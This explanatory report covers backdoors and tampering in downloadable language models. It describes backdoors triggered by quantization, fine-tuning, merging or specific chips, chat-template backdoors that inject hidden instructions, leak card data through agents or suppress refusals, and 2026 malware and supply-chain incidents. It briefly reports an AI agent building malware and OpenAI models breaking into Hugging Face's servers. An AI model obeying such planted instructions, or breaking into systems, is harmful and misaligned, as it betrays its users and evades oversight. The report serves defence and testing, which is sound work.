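Petrowitsch and colleagues accept that no detector can catch every backdoor, because backdoors can in principle be undetectable. The best-known proof is in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir. Its two main results are about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

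One result uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. An attacker takes a normal classifier *f* and builds a second one, *f*′, that checks every input *x* for a signature hidden in its fine details:

*f*′(*x*) = the attacker's choice, if *x* contains a valid signature
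*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*), otherwise

Suppose a tester can send inputs to both classifiers but see only their outputs. To find an input on which the two differ, the tester would have to forge a digital signature. So if secure signatures exist, an efficient tester has only a negligible probability of finding even one such input. This holds for any classifier, however many tests such a tester can run.

The theorem rules out certifying a model from its answers to questions alone, at least against an attacker who can build a signature checker into it. Methods that inspect weights or activations might still work, because someone who runs the model locally can examine these and might notice the checker.

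The other result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. Their first layer consists of random numbers, and training changes only what comes after it. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution, which hides a secret pattern in them. For one such design, called random Fourier features, telling the two distributions apart would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. If they are right, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model of this design from a clean one. The paper proves a related result for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

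This second theorem does not apply to the models people download, because language models have many layers and training changes all of them. The attackers in the experiments above used ordinary fine-tuning, which often leaves traces, rather than cryptography. The theorems are a reason not to expect a universal scanner, but they don't show that looking for today's backdoors is pointless.

### Who can run these tests

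The methods differ greatly in what a defender needs to use them. Trying each of 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts, for example, requires 3.6 million answers from the model.

| Method | What it needs | Who could realistically run it |
|---|---|---|
| High-temperature probe (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The weights and a way to recognise a harmful command | A user |
| Leaked-text scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The weights, access to the model's attention, and a measure of the payload | A technically skilled user, a company or a hub |
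| Comparison with the original model (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The weights of both models | A company or a hub |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A trusted model, hardware to fine-tune it, and a person to read the ranking | A company or a hub |
| Trying tokens one by one (Hughes and colleagues) | The weights, a known type of harm, and millions of answers | A company or a hub |
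| Weight audit (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The original model and a clean fine-tune made with the same recipe | A hub, if the publisher is honest about the recipe |
| Deleting parts of the model (Hughes and colleagues) | The weights and a tolerance for worse answers | A company |

A model hub is in the best position to scan for backdoors, because one scan could protect everyone who downloads the file. Haselhorst and colleagues want models to be checked automatically when they are uploaded, but their own check still needs a human reader. A hub would also have to scan every quantized copy and fine-tune separately, since whoever makes one can add a new backdoor. If the scanner were public, an attacker could run it privately and upload only a model that passed.

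## Whether the model that was tested is the model that runs

A scan or benchmark score applies only to the exact model tested. Testers usually examine the weights the developer released, but users are more likely to run a quantized copy from another publisher, with the chat template bundled in the file, on a different runtime and chip. Provos's advice to pin a tested version works only if the firm tested the whole setup it will use. Researchers have built attacks that exploit each of these differences, so that a model passes its tests in one setting and misbehaves in another.

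### Weights that turn harmful when quantized

Quantization rounds weights, so many different weights end up with the same stored value. With a scale of 0.02, every weight between 0.09 and 0.11 gets the code 5 and comes back as 0.10. Suppose an attacker trains a model to write insecure code, and one of its weights is 0.108. The attacker then trains the model again to write secure code, but keeps that weight between 0.09 and 0.11, and it ends up at 0.092. The attacker publishes this second version, which writes secure code until someone quantizes it. Quantization then changes the weight to 0.10, the same value it would have produced from the insecure version. Because the attacker does this across the whole model, quantizing the published version makes it write insecure code again.

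*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that this attack works on language models with 1 to 7 billion weights. On tasks that invite four kinds of security hole, 70.5% of the answers from the original StarCoder-3b, a coding model, were free of them. The attacked version scored 82.6% at full precision, so a careful user might have preferred it. After quantization to 8 bits, it scored only 2.8%. Its score on a general programming test was almost the same as the original's (19.8% against 20.2%), so that test would not have revealed the change.

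The attacker has to know which values round to the same code. This is easy to work out for simple methods, where the largest weight in each block sets the scale. The usual GGUF methods instead search for the scale that gives the smallest error over a whole block, so changing one weight can affect how its neighbours round. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that approximate limits on how far each weight can move are enough. They froze some of the weights and let the others move only towards the values they would round to, which usually leaves the codes unchanged.

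The attack was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, which originally wrote secure code 71.5% of the time. The attacked model did so 99.9% of the time at full precision, but only 20.0% of the time at the common GGUF setting that averages 4.89 bits per weight. A single attacked model could also target nine GGUF settings at once. It wrote secure code every time at full precision, and between 11.3% and 44.4% of the time after quantization, depending on the setting.

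The person who quantizes the model in this attack can be honest. A volunteer downloads a model that passes its tests, converts it in the normal way and unknowingly uploads a harmful file. Proof that a trustworthy person made the conversion would not help the user.

These attacks target particular quantization methods, but an attacker doesn't have to guess which one people will use. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) treats every conversion as a small change to the weights, and trains a model to behave well as released but misbehave when its weights are changed slightly. The paper tests 13 conversions, including quantization, pruning (deleting some weights to save space) and merging (combining the weights of two models). Before conversion, the hidden behaviour appeared on at most 6% of test prompts. After conversion, it appeared on at least 20% of prompts in 137 of the 156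 combinations of model, behaviour and conversion.

For GGUF at the 4.89-bit setting, the success rate ranged from 10% to 92% across three behaviours in the two models studied most closely. With another 4-bit method, the sample text used in the conversion also mattered. One attack succeeded 16% of the time with one collection of text and 82% to 95% of the time with three others. A clean test of one publisher's 4-bit copy is therefore weak evidence that another publisher's 4-bit copy is safe, and Wang and Buyya found that copies from different publishers are almost never identical.

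One of the three behaviours was a backdoor that also needed a trigger phrase. In the original weights the phrase did almost nothing, but after conversion to GGUF it made the Llama model answer in Chinese on 78% of triggered prompts and the Qwen model on 38%. A scanner searching the original weights for a trigger would have had very little to find.

Users can check for all of these attacks by testing the quantized file. Egashira and colleagues recommend this, and want hubs to test quantized versions of the models they host. They also tried adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing, which pushes many weights across a rounding boundary. On a model called Phi-2, the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% without hurting the model's programming score. With a tenth as much noise, the share was only 32.6%, and with ten times as much, the model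 could barely program.

Egashira and colleagues found in their later work that noise also protects GGUF files, but the right amount differs between models. Zhan and colleagues use the same kind of noise to imitate quantization during training, so adding noise to one of their models might trigger the attack instead of preventing it. A user who adds noise therefore still has to test the result.

### A changed chat template

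A model can also behave differently when its weights match the original exactly, because the chat template controls the text it receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* studies an attacker who downloads a GGUF file, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and uploads it again. If the user's latest message contains a certain ordinary phrase, the new lines insert a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, where models are trained to follow instructions. Otherwise, the template produces the same text as the original.

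The researchers work for Fujitsu and for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. They tested 18 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions in four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the phrase. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no phrase. It fell to 15% when the altered template and the phrase were both present, but changed by only about 2 points when just one of them was. The wrong answers sounded plausible. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

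Changing the runtime did not help. The team repeated the test with three of the models on four runtimes, including llama.cpp and Ollama, and the success rates were similar because every runtime runs whatever template is in the file. Larger models were not safer either. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2% of the triggered questions correctly. The attack relies on the model following instructions, and models that did this better were generally easier to attack, although the study does not establish that one caused the other.

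When a model can use tools, the same method can steal data. The team gave a Qwen model with an altered template control of a web browser and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The labels on the payment form triggered the attack, so ordinary shopping was enough to start it. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the card details to the attacker's address and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached the payment form, it sent nothing.

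Four trials is a small sample, but the team also ran a larger test on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. When the trigger was present, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases for two models and in 19% for another, which often reached its token limit while reasoning. A defence against prompt injection made no measurable difference. It marks text from outside sources such as emails, whereas the template's instruction is part of the prompt's own structure.

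The team uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face and later removed them. Hugging Face's scans for malicious code raised no warning, because the templates contained only ordinary conditions and text. The team told Hugging Face and the maker of LM Studio about the problem before publishing, but neither had committed to a fix by then.

This attack is easier to catch than a change in the weights. A user can extract the template from the file and find any added lines by comparing it with the one the developer published. Honest publishers also edit templates, for example to add safety instructions, so someone has to read the differences and work out what they do. Replacing the template with the developer's own is often simpler.

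### The same file on a different chip

Even identical files with identical templates can give different results, because computers round numbers and different chips do the arithmetic in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 small numbers that add up to exactly 1. NVIDIA's A100 chip gets 0.99999994, and its H100 gets 0.99999905.

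Differences this small normally don't matter, but an attacker can exploit them by training a model until a chosen input lies almost exactly on the border between two answers. The attacker then makes tiny changes to the weights until rounding causes two chips to give different answers. Möller and colleagues did this with three image classifiers on five NVIDIA set-ups. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on average, except between two set-ups that did identical arithmetic for one of the models. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original accuracy.

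These backdoors affected only images the attacker had picked in advance, and the method stopped working well with more than four images per model. After a single step of further training on clean data, between 0% and 6% of the backdoors still worked.

CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) applies the idea to a language model with tools. Researchers at the security company typed a greeting into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had permission to run commands. The Calculator app opened when the model was running on a Mac. On an A100, the model replied politely to the same greeting and opened nothing. The weight files on the two machines had the same hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and the model did not check which device it was running on.

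The difference comes from extremely small numbers. The 16-bit format that stores this model's weights can hold ordinary positive numbers down to 2⁻¹²⁶, and reserves a special range for smaller ones, down to 2⁻¹³³. CertiK took 4,096 numbers equal to plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰ and doubled them on both machines:

2 × 2⁻¹³⁰ = 2⁻¹²⁹

The A100 gave the right answer all 4,096 times, and the Mac returned zero every time.

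CertiK had chosen these numbers, so the arithmetic test did not show that such a difference could matter inside a working model. CertiK then trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B on the A100 and loaded the same weights onto the Mac. One experiment tested whether the choice of machine could change the model's decision to refuse a request. In the other, the Calculator demonstration, CertiK first trained the model to request the tool, then trained part of the network to suppress the request. The suppression depends on tiny numbers that the A100 keeps but the Mac turns into zero, so it fails on the Mac.

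CertiK's demonstration used one model with 16-bit weights, one kind of Mac and one kind of NVIDIA chip. Quantizing the model would change almost every weight, so the effect might not survive in the smaller files that most people run at home. The demonstration is more relevant to a firm that tests a model on rented NVIDIA hardware and then runs the same 16-bit weights on its employees' Macs. CertiK concludes that firms should audit a model where it will run. CertiK sells audits, but this advice follows from its findings.

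Software can cause similar differences on a single machine. Möller and colleagues cite work in which an ordinary compiler, a program that rearranges a model's calculations to make them faster, activated hidden behaviour in the model. In either case, the check is to run the tests on the same kind of chip, with the same software and settings, as in everyday use.

### Further training that activates the behaviour

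Some users fine-tune a downloaded model on their own examples, which changes the weights after the original test. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that can become less safe when fine-tuned, even on clean examples. During training, they repeatedly made a temporary copy of the model, fine-tuned it briefly on general data and checked whether it misbehaved. They then adjusted the original so that later copies would misbehave more, while keeping the original's behaviour close to normal.

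In one test, Phi-2 had a hidden behaviour of mentioning McDonald's in answers on unrelated subjects. It did so in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning, and in 44% to 65% after fine-tuning on programming, mathematics or medical questions. After fine-tuning on general instructions, which directly taught the model to answer normally, the rate was 0.6%.

Another test used the attack to remove a model's safeguards. The compromised model, a version of Llama with 3 billion weights, complied with 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 56% to 95% afterwards, depending on the training data. Fine-tuning often weakens safeguards by accident, so these results need to be compared with those of a clean model, which complied with 11% to 43% after the same training. The attack therefore accounted for much of the rise but not all of it.

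The attack's success depended heavily on how the user fine-tuned the model, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to the user's choices. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, fine-tuning on medical questions with common default settings produced the advertisement in 43.6% of answers. When the user trained an adapter instead of the full model, the rate was 8.8%. With three other learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step, it was between 0.6% and 4.8%. An attacker could still affect users who keep the defaults, but would miss many others. The team tested no model with more than 3 billion weights.

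Combining a suspect model with a clean one can be just as risky. Zhan and colleagues merged an attacked Llama model with someone else's fine-tune that they had checked was safe. The attacked model complied with 6% of harmful requests before merging and 93% to 98% afterward, across three merging methods. In a preliminary experiment, they also found that ordinary fine-tuning can activate their attack.

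Users who fine-tune or merge models tend to test the skill they wanted to improve. A firm that trains a model on medical questions may be pleased with the answers and never notice that the model has lost its safeguards. The firm should repeat the original safety tests on the finished model. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, the hidden behaviour appears after a few hundred training steps, so an early test may save the cost of a full training run.

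### Extra steps in the calculation

Most model formats store weights and leave the runtime to define the calculations. Some, such as ONNX, also store a computation graph, which lists the calculations the runtime should perform and their order. An attacker can add steps to this graph while leaving the weights almost unchanged.

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) did this to Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. The technique comes from HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security. The added steps check the start of the prompt for a trigger phrase and, if it is there, shift the model's internal calculations in a direction that suppresses refusals. More than 60% of the harmful requests the team then tried succeeded. The team disguised the added steps as standard parts of a model, so a quick look at the graph might not reveal them.

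This payload mainly helps someone who wants forbidden answers, and does little harm to an owner who is the only user. The owner of a public chatbot is at greater risk, because any visitor who knows the phrase could switch off its safeguards. This attack does not affect people who run GGUF files in llama.cpp, because llama.cpp supplies the calculations itself. Anyone who needs an ONNX file can create one from the developer's weights, or compare an existing file's graph with the graph of one created that way.

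### Testing the setup that will be used

A test result carries over only if five things stay the same: the weights, their precision, the chat template, the runtime and the hardware. The weights include any adapter or later fine-tuning. The runtime includes its version, its settings and any graph or compiled code it uses. A practical test on the user's own setup could go like this:

1. Keep the exact model file, and record its hash, the version and settings of the runtime, and the chip.
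2. Compare the file's template with the developer's, and read every difference.
3. Run realistic tasks on the finished setup, with its tools but with fake credentials and no real network.
4. Run the same tasks with the developer's original weights and template, on a rented machine if necessary.
5. Compare how often each version writes insecure code, refuses harmless requests, complies with harmful ones, includes unexpected web addresses or calls tools nobody asked it to use.

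A modest test is enough to detect many of these attacks. When the trigger is quantization or fine-tuning, the user has already activated the harmful behaviour, so it appears on ordinary prompts. The attacked Llama model in *Mind the Gap* wrote secure code 20% of the time at the common GGUF setting. If the answers were independent and the tasks allowed for the kind of vulnerability the attacker had planted, the chance of ten secure answers in a row would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Even a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts has about a 0.5% chance of not appearing in 50 prompts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

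The test is much weaker when the attack also needs a particular phrase, as the altered templates and one of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors do. Users can find a phrase hidden in the template by reading it. A phrase hidden in the weights poses the same problem as any other backdoor, and the original version may contain it too.

A difference between the two versions also does not prove an attack, because careless quantization can ruin a model, as Patodiya found. The user can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, for example by running the quantized file with the developer's template. If the problem disappears, the template that was replaced caused it.

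Few home users will do all of this, and someone who only chats with a model has less reason to. A firm that gives a model access to passwords or customer data could do it in a few days, but would need to repeat the tests after replacing the model file, updating the runtime or buying different hardware. Publishers of quantized models could do some of the testing on each file they upload, but they can't test it on every chip or with every later fine-tune.

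## Tampered model files and local software found in use

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF files. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day, as Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The title overstates the finding, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people and nobody knows how many computers the files infected.

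### A program stored behind the weights

Two of the five repositories belonged to an account called Mir2k. The header of a GGUF file defines where the weights begin and end, and runtimes such as llama.cpp ignore anything after the weights. Mir2k put a Windows program there. The model loaded and answered as usual, and no runtime gave a warning. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the program so that it no longer looked like a program.

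A program in that position cannot start by itself, so Mir2k used the chat template to get the user to start it. The template added a hidden instruction that made the model begin every answer with a one-line command. Anyone who copied the command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, would extract the program from the model file and run it.

Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November, so a user who read a template before then would have found nothing wrong. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), people had downloaded the two models 1,488 and 458 times by 27 November, but copies downloaded before the change contain only the program. At most 1,946 downloads, and probably far fewer, therefore included the complete attack.

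The program steals passwords saved in browsers, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and can watch through the webcam. It also mines cryptocurrency for the attacker when the computer is idle. Because the program arrives inside the model file, a user could start it even on an offline machine, though it could not send anything to the attacker until the machine reconnected.

The other three repositories came from an account called timdedid and held identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. Their templates targeted agents. When a user's message contained one very common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. An agent with access to PowerShell could follow that instruction without the user copying anything. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had measured the same kind of attack in the laboratory.

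The timdedid attack works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions and the agent has permission to run the command. A model this small may not follow them reliably, and nobody has published a success rate. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

### How the hubs responded

The download count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama on 29 November, with 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) that the copy's hash matched the malicious file in Malspark's analysis.

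Hugging Face's antivirus scan, which uses an engine from Cisco, had not caught the files. According to the hub's documentation, cited by KIberblick, the scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models has 9 billion weights, which take about 5 GB at 4.5 bits each. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners also flagged nothing when Düzgün ran them on the live files, so size was not the only obstacle.

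### What the rates leave out

The scan gives two rates, depending on which repositories count. Faisal puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310.

5 ÷ 3,273,389 ≈ 1.5 per million repositories

5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 22 per million GGUF repositories

The second rate is more relevant to local users, since all five files were in GGUF format. The rate is higher still for users who download "uncensored" models, which all five repositories advertised. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. Five out of 6,500 is about 1 in 1,300. This comparison is rough, because the counts are four months apart and the five malicious models may not all have carried those labels.

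These figures don't measure the chance that a given download is malicious, because most people choose popular models from established publishers, while Mir2k was a new account. All five repositories also came from just two attackers, so one more attacker with a dozen uploads would have more than tripled the rate.

The scan also counts only files online that day, so it misses malicious files that Hugging Face had already removed. The result also depends on the definition of malicious. *Canary*, an undated audit without a named author, lists 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, or about 130 per million. It counts templates that suppress content or change answers as malicious, which may partly explain why its rate is six times higher than the scan's.

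The scan reported no backdoors trained into weights in the 3.27 million repositories, but it could not have detected any, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Malspark's tool reads the chat template and checks for data after the weights. A backdoored model such as those in the SilentCall experiment can have an ordinary template and nothing after its weights, so it would pass.

The tool's repair function has the same limitation. It removes the extra data and builds a clean file but leaves the weights unchanged, and the attacker who supplied them could have altered them too. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model would do better to delete it once any investigation is over and get another from a publisher they have reason to trust.

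### Files that run code on loading

Pickle files are an older and simpler way to attack users, because opening one is enough to run the attacker's code. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository, found on 30 March, that was presented as a Qwen2 model. It contained only a 10.2 KB pickle file, with no real weights. The file connected the victim's computer to a server from which the attacker could send it commands. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either passed it or not yet finished checking it.

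Hosting sites don't always remove the malicious model files they detect. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes pickle files that posed as an adapter and, when loaded, searched the computer for sensitive data. Hugging Face had marked the repository as unsafe, but anybody could still download it when Ali reported it on 5 May. A warning that helps someone reading the web page may not stop a script from downloading the file automatically.

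heise online's *Hugging Face* reports earlier malicious models that also gave an attacker remote control of the computer. PointGuard AI's *Hugging Face Has Become a Malware Magnet* cites a Forbes report of more than 3,000 malicious models at a time when the hub held just over a million models and datasets. That would be about 3,000 per million, or 2,000 times Malspark's overall rate, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the hub has become safer. PointGuard AI sells AI security, and the total may include harmless files that researchers uploaded as tests.

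Safetensors closes this route because a file in that format cannot contain a program that runs on loading. It also blocks Mir2k's hiding place, because safetensors loaders reject files with extra data after the weights. But a safetensors model comes with a chat template, usually in a separate file, so an attacker could still use the template half of the method.

Attackers can also put code elsewhere in the repository. In a case from 24 November, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python scripts. If the user had turned on a setting that allows code from the repository to run, the scripts ran before the software read any weights. The attacker used an AI agent, which tested the malware on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published its own password and access key. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face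 Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) adds that Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and that JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

A user who uses only safetensors and GGUF files and never enables that setting avoids both pickle files and such scripts. The remaining danger is that someone persuades the user to run a separate program, as Mir2k tried to do.

### Familiar names and strange files

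The most downloaded malicious repository of 2026 relied on persuading users to run a script. In May, an account called Open-OSS copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added an instruction to run the script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login sessions. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

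HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated those numbers. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. So 244,000 is a poor guide to how many people downloaded the files, and fewer still will have run the script. Even so, the inflated count helped the attacker by putting the repository where real users would see it. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account, several of which were named after popular models in GGUF format.

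Users would find it harder to notice a takeover of an abandoned account than a lookalike name, because the account name would be correct. If a hub lets a newcomer register the name of a deleted account, software that still requests a model under that name could receive the newcomer's file. A firm can protect itself by keeping its own copy of each model, or by checking that the hash of every new download matches that of the file it first tested. The attackers in the Mir2k, Privacy Filter and JFrog cases used new or lookalike accounts, not abandoned ones.

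An intruder who controlled the hub itself could tamper with models without using deceptive names. In early July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The intrusion reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

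That is only partly reassuring. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove the intruder lacked the access to publish one. A user who had recorded a model's hash before July could check whether the file had changed, without relying on the company's investigation.

### Attacks on the software around the model

Attackers have successfully targeted the programs that run models, though most users worry less about these programs than about the models themselves. In 2026, attackers twice inserted malware into LiteLLM, a Python library and server that gives other software a single way to reach many models, including local ones that run on vLLM.

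The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically on their code. A group called TeamPCP had compromised the scanner, which exposed a key for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. On 24 March, the attackers used the key to release two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and server login keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

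PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the two versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, since PyPI ran the service and published the time from upload to first report and from report to removal. The download count also fits the longer period:

119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 per minute

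At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, roughly 46% would have fetched a malicious version. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The official LiteLLM server image was unaffected because its developers had specified an exact version of every package in it.

Download counts again overstate the number of victims, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build systems. The second number is more than three times PyPI's download count, so it probably includes systems that never installed the malware. CloudSEK says the figures are a reconstruction of exposure and still need independent verification.

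The evidence of harm is better for the October attack. LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing an internal key in May. It removed the file but never cancelled the key. An attacker used the key to reach the project's code, and on 21 October LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026) traces the theft to code that ran whenever Python started, so a program that never used LiteLLM could still trigger it.

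Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach, but the attacker evidently had someone's credentials.

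In May this year, attackers also published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python library, along with more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM's users were safe this time because LiteLLM does not use the Mistral library.

### Old versions and new ones

Pinning every package to a set version would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM releases, but it can also keep an ordinary flaw in place. After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers checked version 1.82.6 and found it clean, then released 1.83.0 as a safe replacement. Both versions had a flaw in the code that checks access keys that let outsiders send commands to the server's database. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* lists every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. According to a Security Affairs headline, attackers first exploited the flaw 36 hours after it was disclosed. A firm that had stayed on a version the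 developers had approved was therefore exposed, unless it updated within that time or kept outsiders from reaching the server.

PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing a new release, unless it is a security fix. A three-day wait would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM versions, since each stayed on PyPI for less than three hours. The same rule works badly for model files. The first Mir2k model had been online for four days when its template changed, so the wait would have to restart with every change to the repository.

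Flaws in the runtime affect more home users than LiteLLM does. Tokarev and Itach reported vulnerabilities in llama.cpp that an attacker could use against these users, but their reports are not evidence that anyone has done so.

The evidence on servers open to the internet is similarly limited. Some of the 320,000 in the scan Patodiya cites may be open on purpose, and the count doesn't show how many of them intruders have used.

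### The route that has harmed most users

The table compares the main cases. A download is at best an upper limit on the number of people affected.

| Case in 2026 | Downloads | What else the attack needed | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 pickle file, March | 108 | Someone to load the file | No known victims |
| LiteLLM, March | More than 119,000 | Nothing | Estimates of exposure |
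| Fake Privacy Filter, May | About 244,000, probably inflated | Someone to run a script | Number of victims unknown |
| LiteLLM, October | About 49,000 | Python to start | The attacker tested stolen logins |
| Mir2k and timdedid, November | 2,807 | Someone to run a command, or an agent to obey one | Number of infections unknown |

Compromised software packages have probably done the most harm so far. The two LiteLLM attacks account for about 168,000 downloads, 60 times as many as the five GGUF repositories. They also required users only to install or update a well-known package.

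This conclusion holds better for firms than for people at home. Many LiteLLM users only connect to hosted models, and someone who chats with a model in LM Studio has little reason to install LiteLLM. A fake or altered model repository is the more likely danger for home users, and the Privacy Filter case may have affected more of them than any other. Antivirus companies could confirm or refute this by publishing how many home computers they found with each malicious program.

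The ranking also favours attacks that are easy to discover. PyPI received its first report of the March malware 79 minutes after the upload, because thousands of people were installing the package and some of them noticed. Mir2k's hidden program stayed online for days. A backdoor in the weights could go unnoticed for much longer, since no hub checks for one. One confirmed backdoor in a model with millions of downloads would overturn the ranking, and so would records of break-ins at even a small share of the 320,000 open servers.

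## What signatures, build records and attestation prove

Software publishers have spent decades developing tools to check whether a download is what its name suggests, and model publishers are now adopting them. Each tool checks something narrow, such as whether two files are identical or whose account released them. None of them can show that a model is harmless, but they could greatly reduce the number of parties a local user has to trust.

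### Hashes

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, although the same file can behave differently on another chip.

A hash helps only if the attacker doesn't control the place where the user looks it up. Muniment, a small publisher, lists a hash for each file in its Hugging Face repository, *Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF*. A user could check a file against its hash to spot a damaged download or an altered copy from another site. But someone who stole Muniment's login could replace both the file and the hash. Muniment also states that it built the files from the official weights. The hashes can't confirm this because they don't show how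 Muniment made the files.

Ollama downloads a manifest that lists a model's parts by hash, then automatically checks each part against it. In *Site problem for ollama pull*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user describes asking for version 6 of an "uncensored" model and getting a manifest that pointed to version 5. A reply suggested that this was probably how the system works and not quite a bug. One forum post is weak evidence of a wider problem, but it illustrates how a file could match its manifest and still be the wrong model.

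### Signatures

A publisher signs a file by combining the file's hash with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who takes over a hub can replace a model and its listed hash, but cannot sign the new file without the private key.

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key signed this exact file. That person may have stolen the key, and the user also has to know whose key to expect. For example, the account that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed its files with its own key, and the signatures would have been valid.

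*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits (recorded changes to code) in a large archive of public projects and found signatures on 17.59% of them. This figure is weak evidence about finished releases, which publishers often sign separately.

Hugging Face also lets people sign changes to their model repositories, but users have had trouble checking these signatures for themselves. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the "verified" mark on its web pages. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated forum thread, someone replying for Hugging Face gave no date for publishing the keys. A mark that only the site can check doesn't help users if an intruder controls the site.

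### A public log of signatures

A developer who signs files with the same key for years has to protect it that whole time. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by using temporary keys tied to accounts that developers already have. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) and *Sentry* (2025) describe how it works. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that login. The developer signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature and the identity in a public log, after which the key is no longer needed.

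The public log shows when someone signed a file. New entries build on the hashes of older ones, so the operator can't delete an entry without leaving evidence. If a thief used Meta's login to sign a model, the signature would be valid, but Meta could discover the signature by monitoring the log for its own name.

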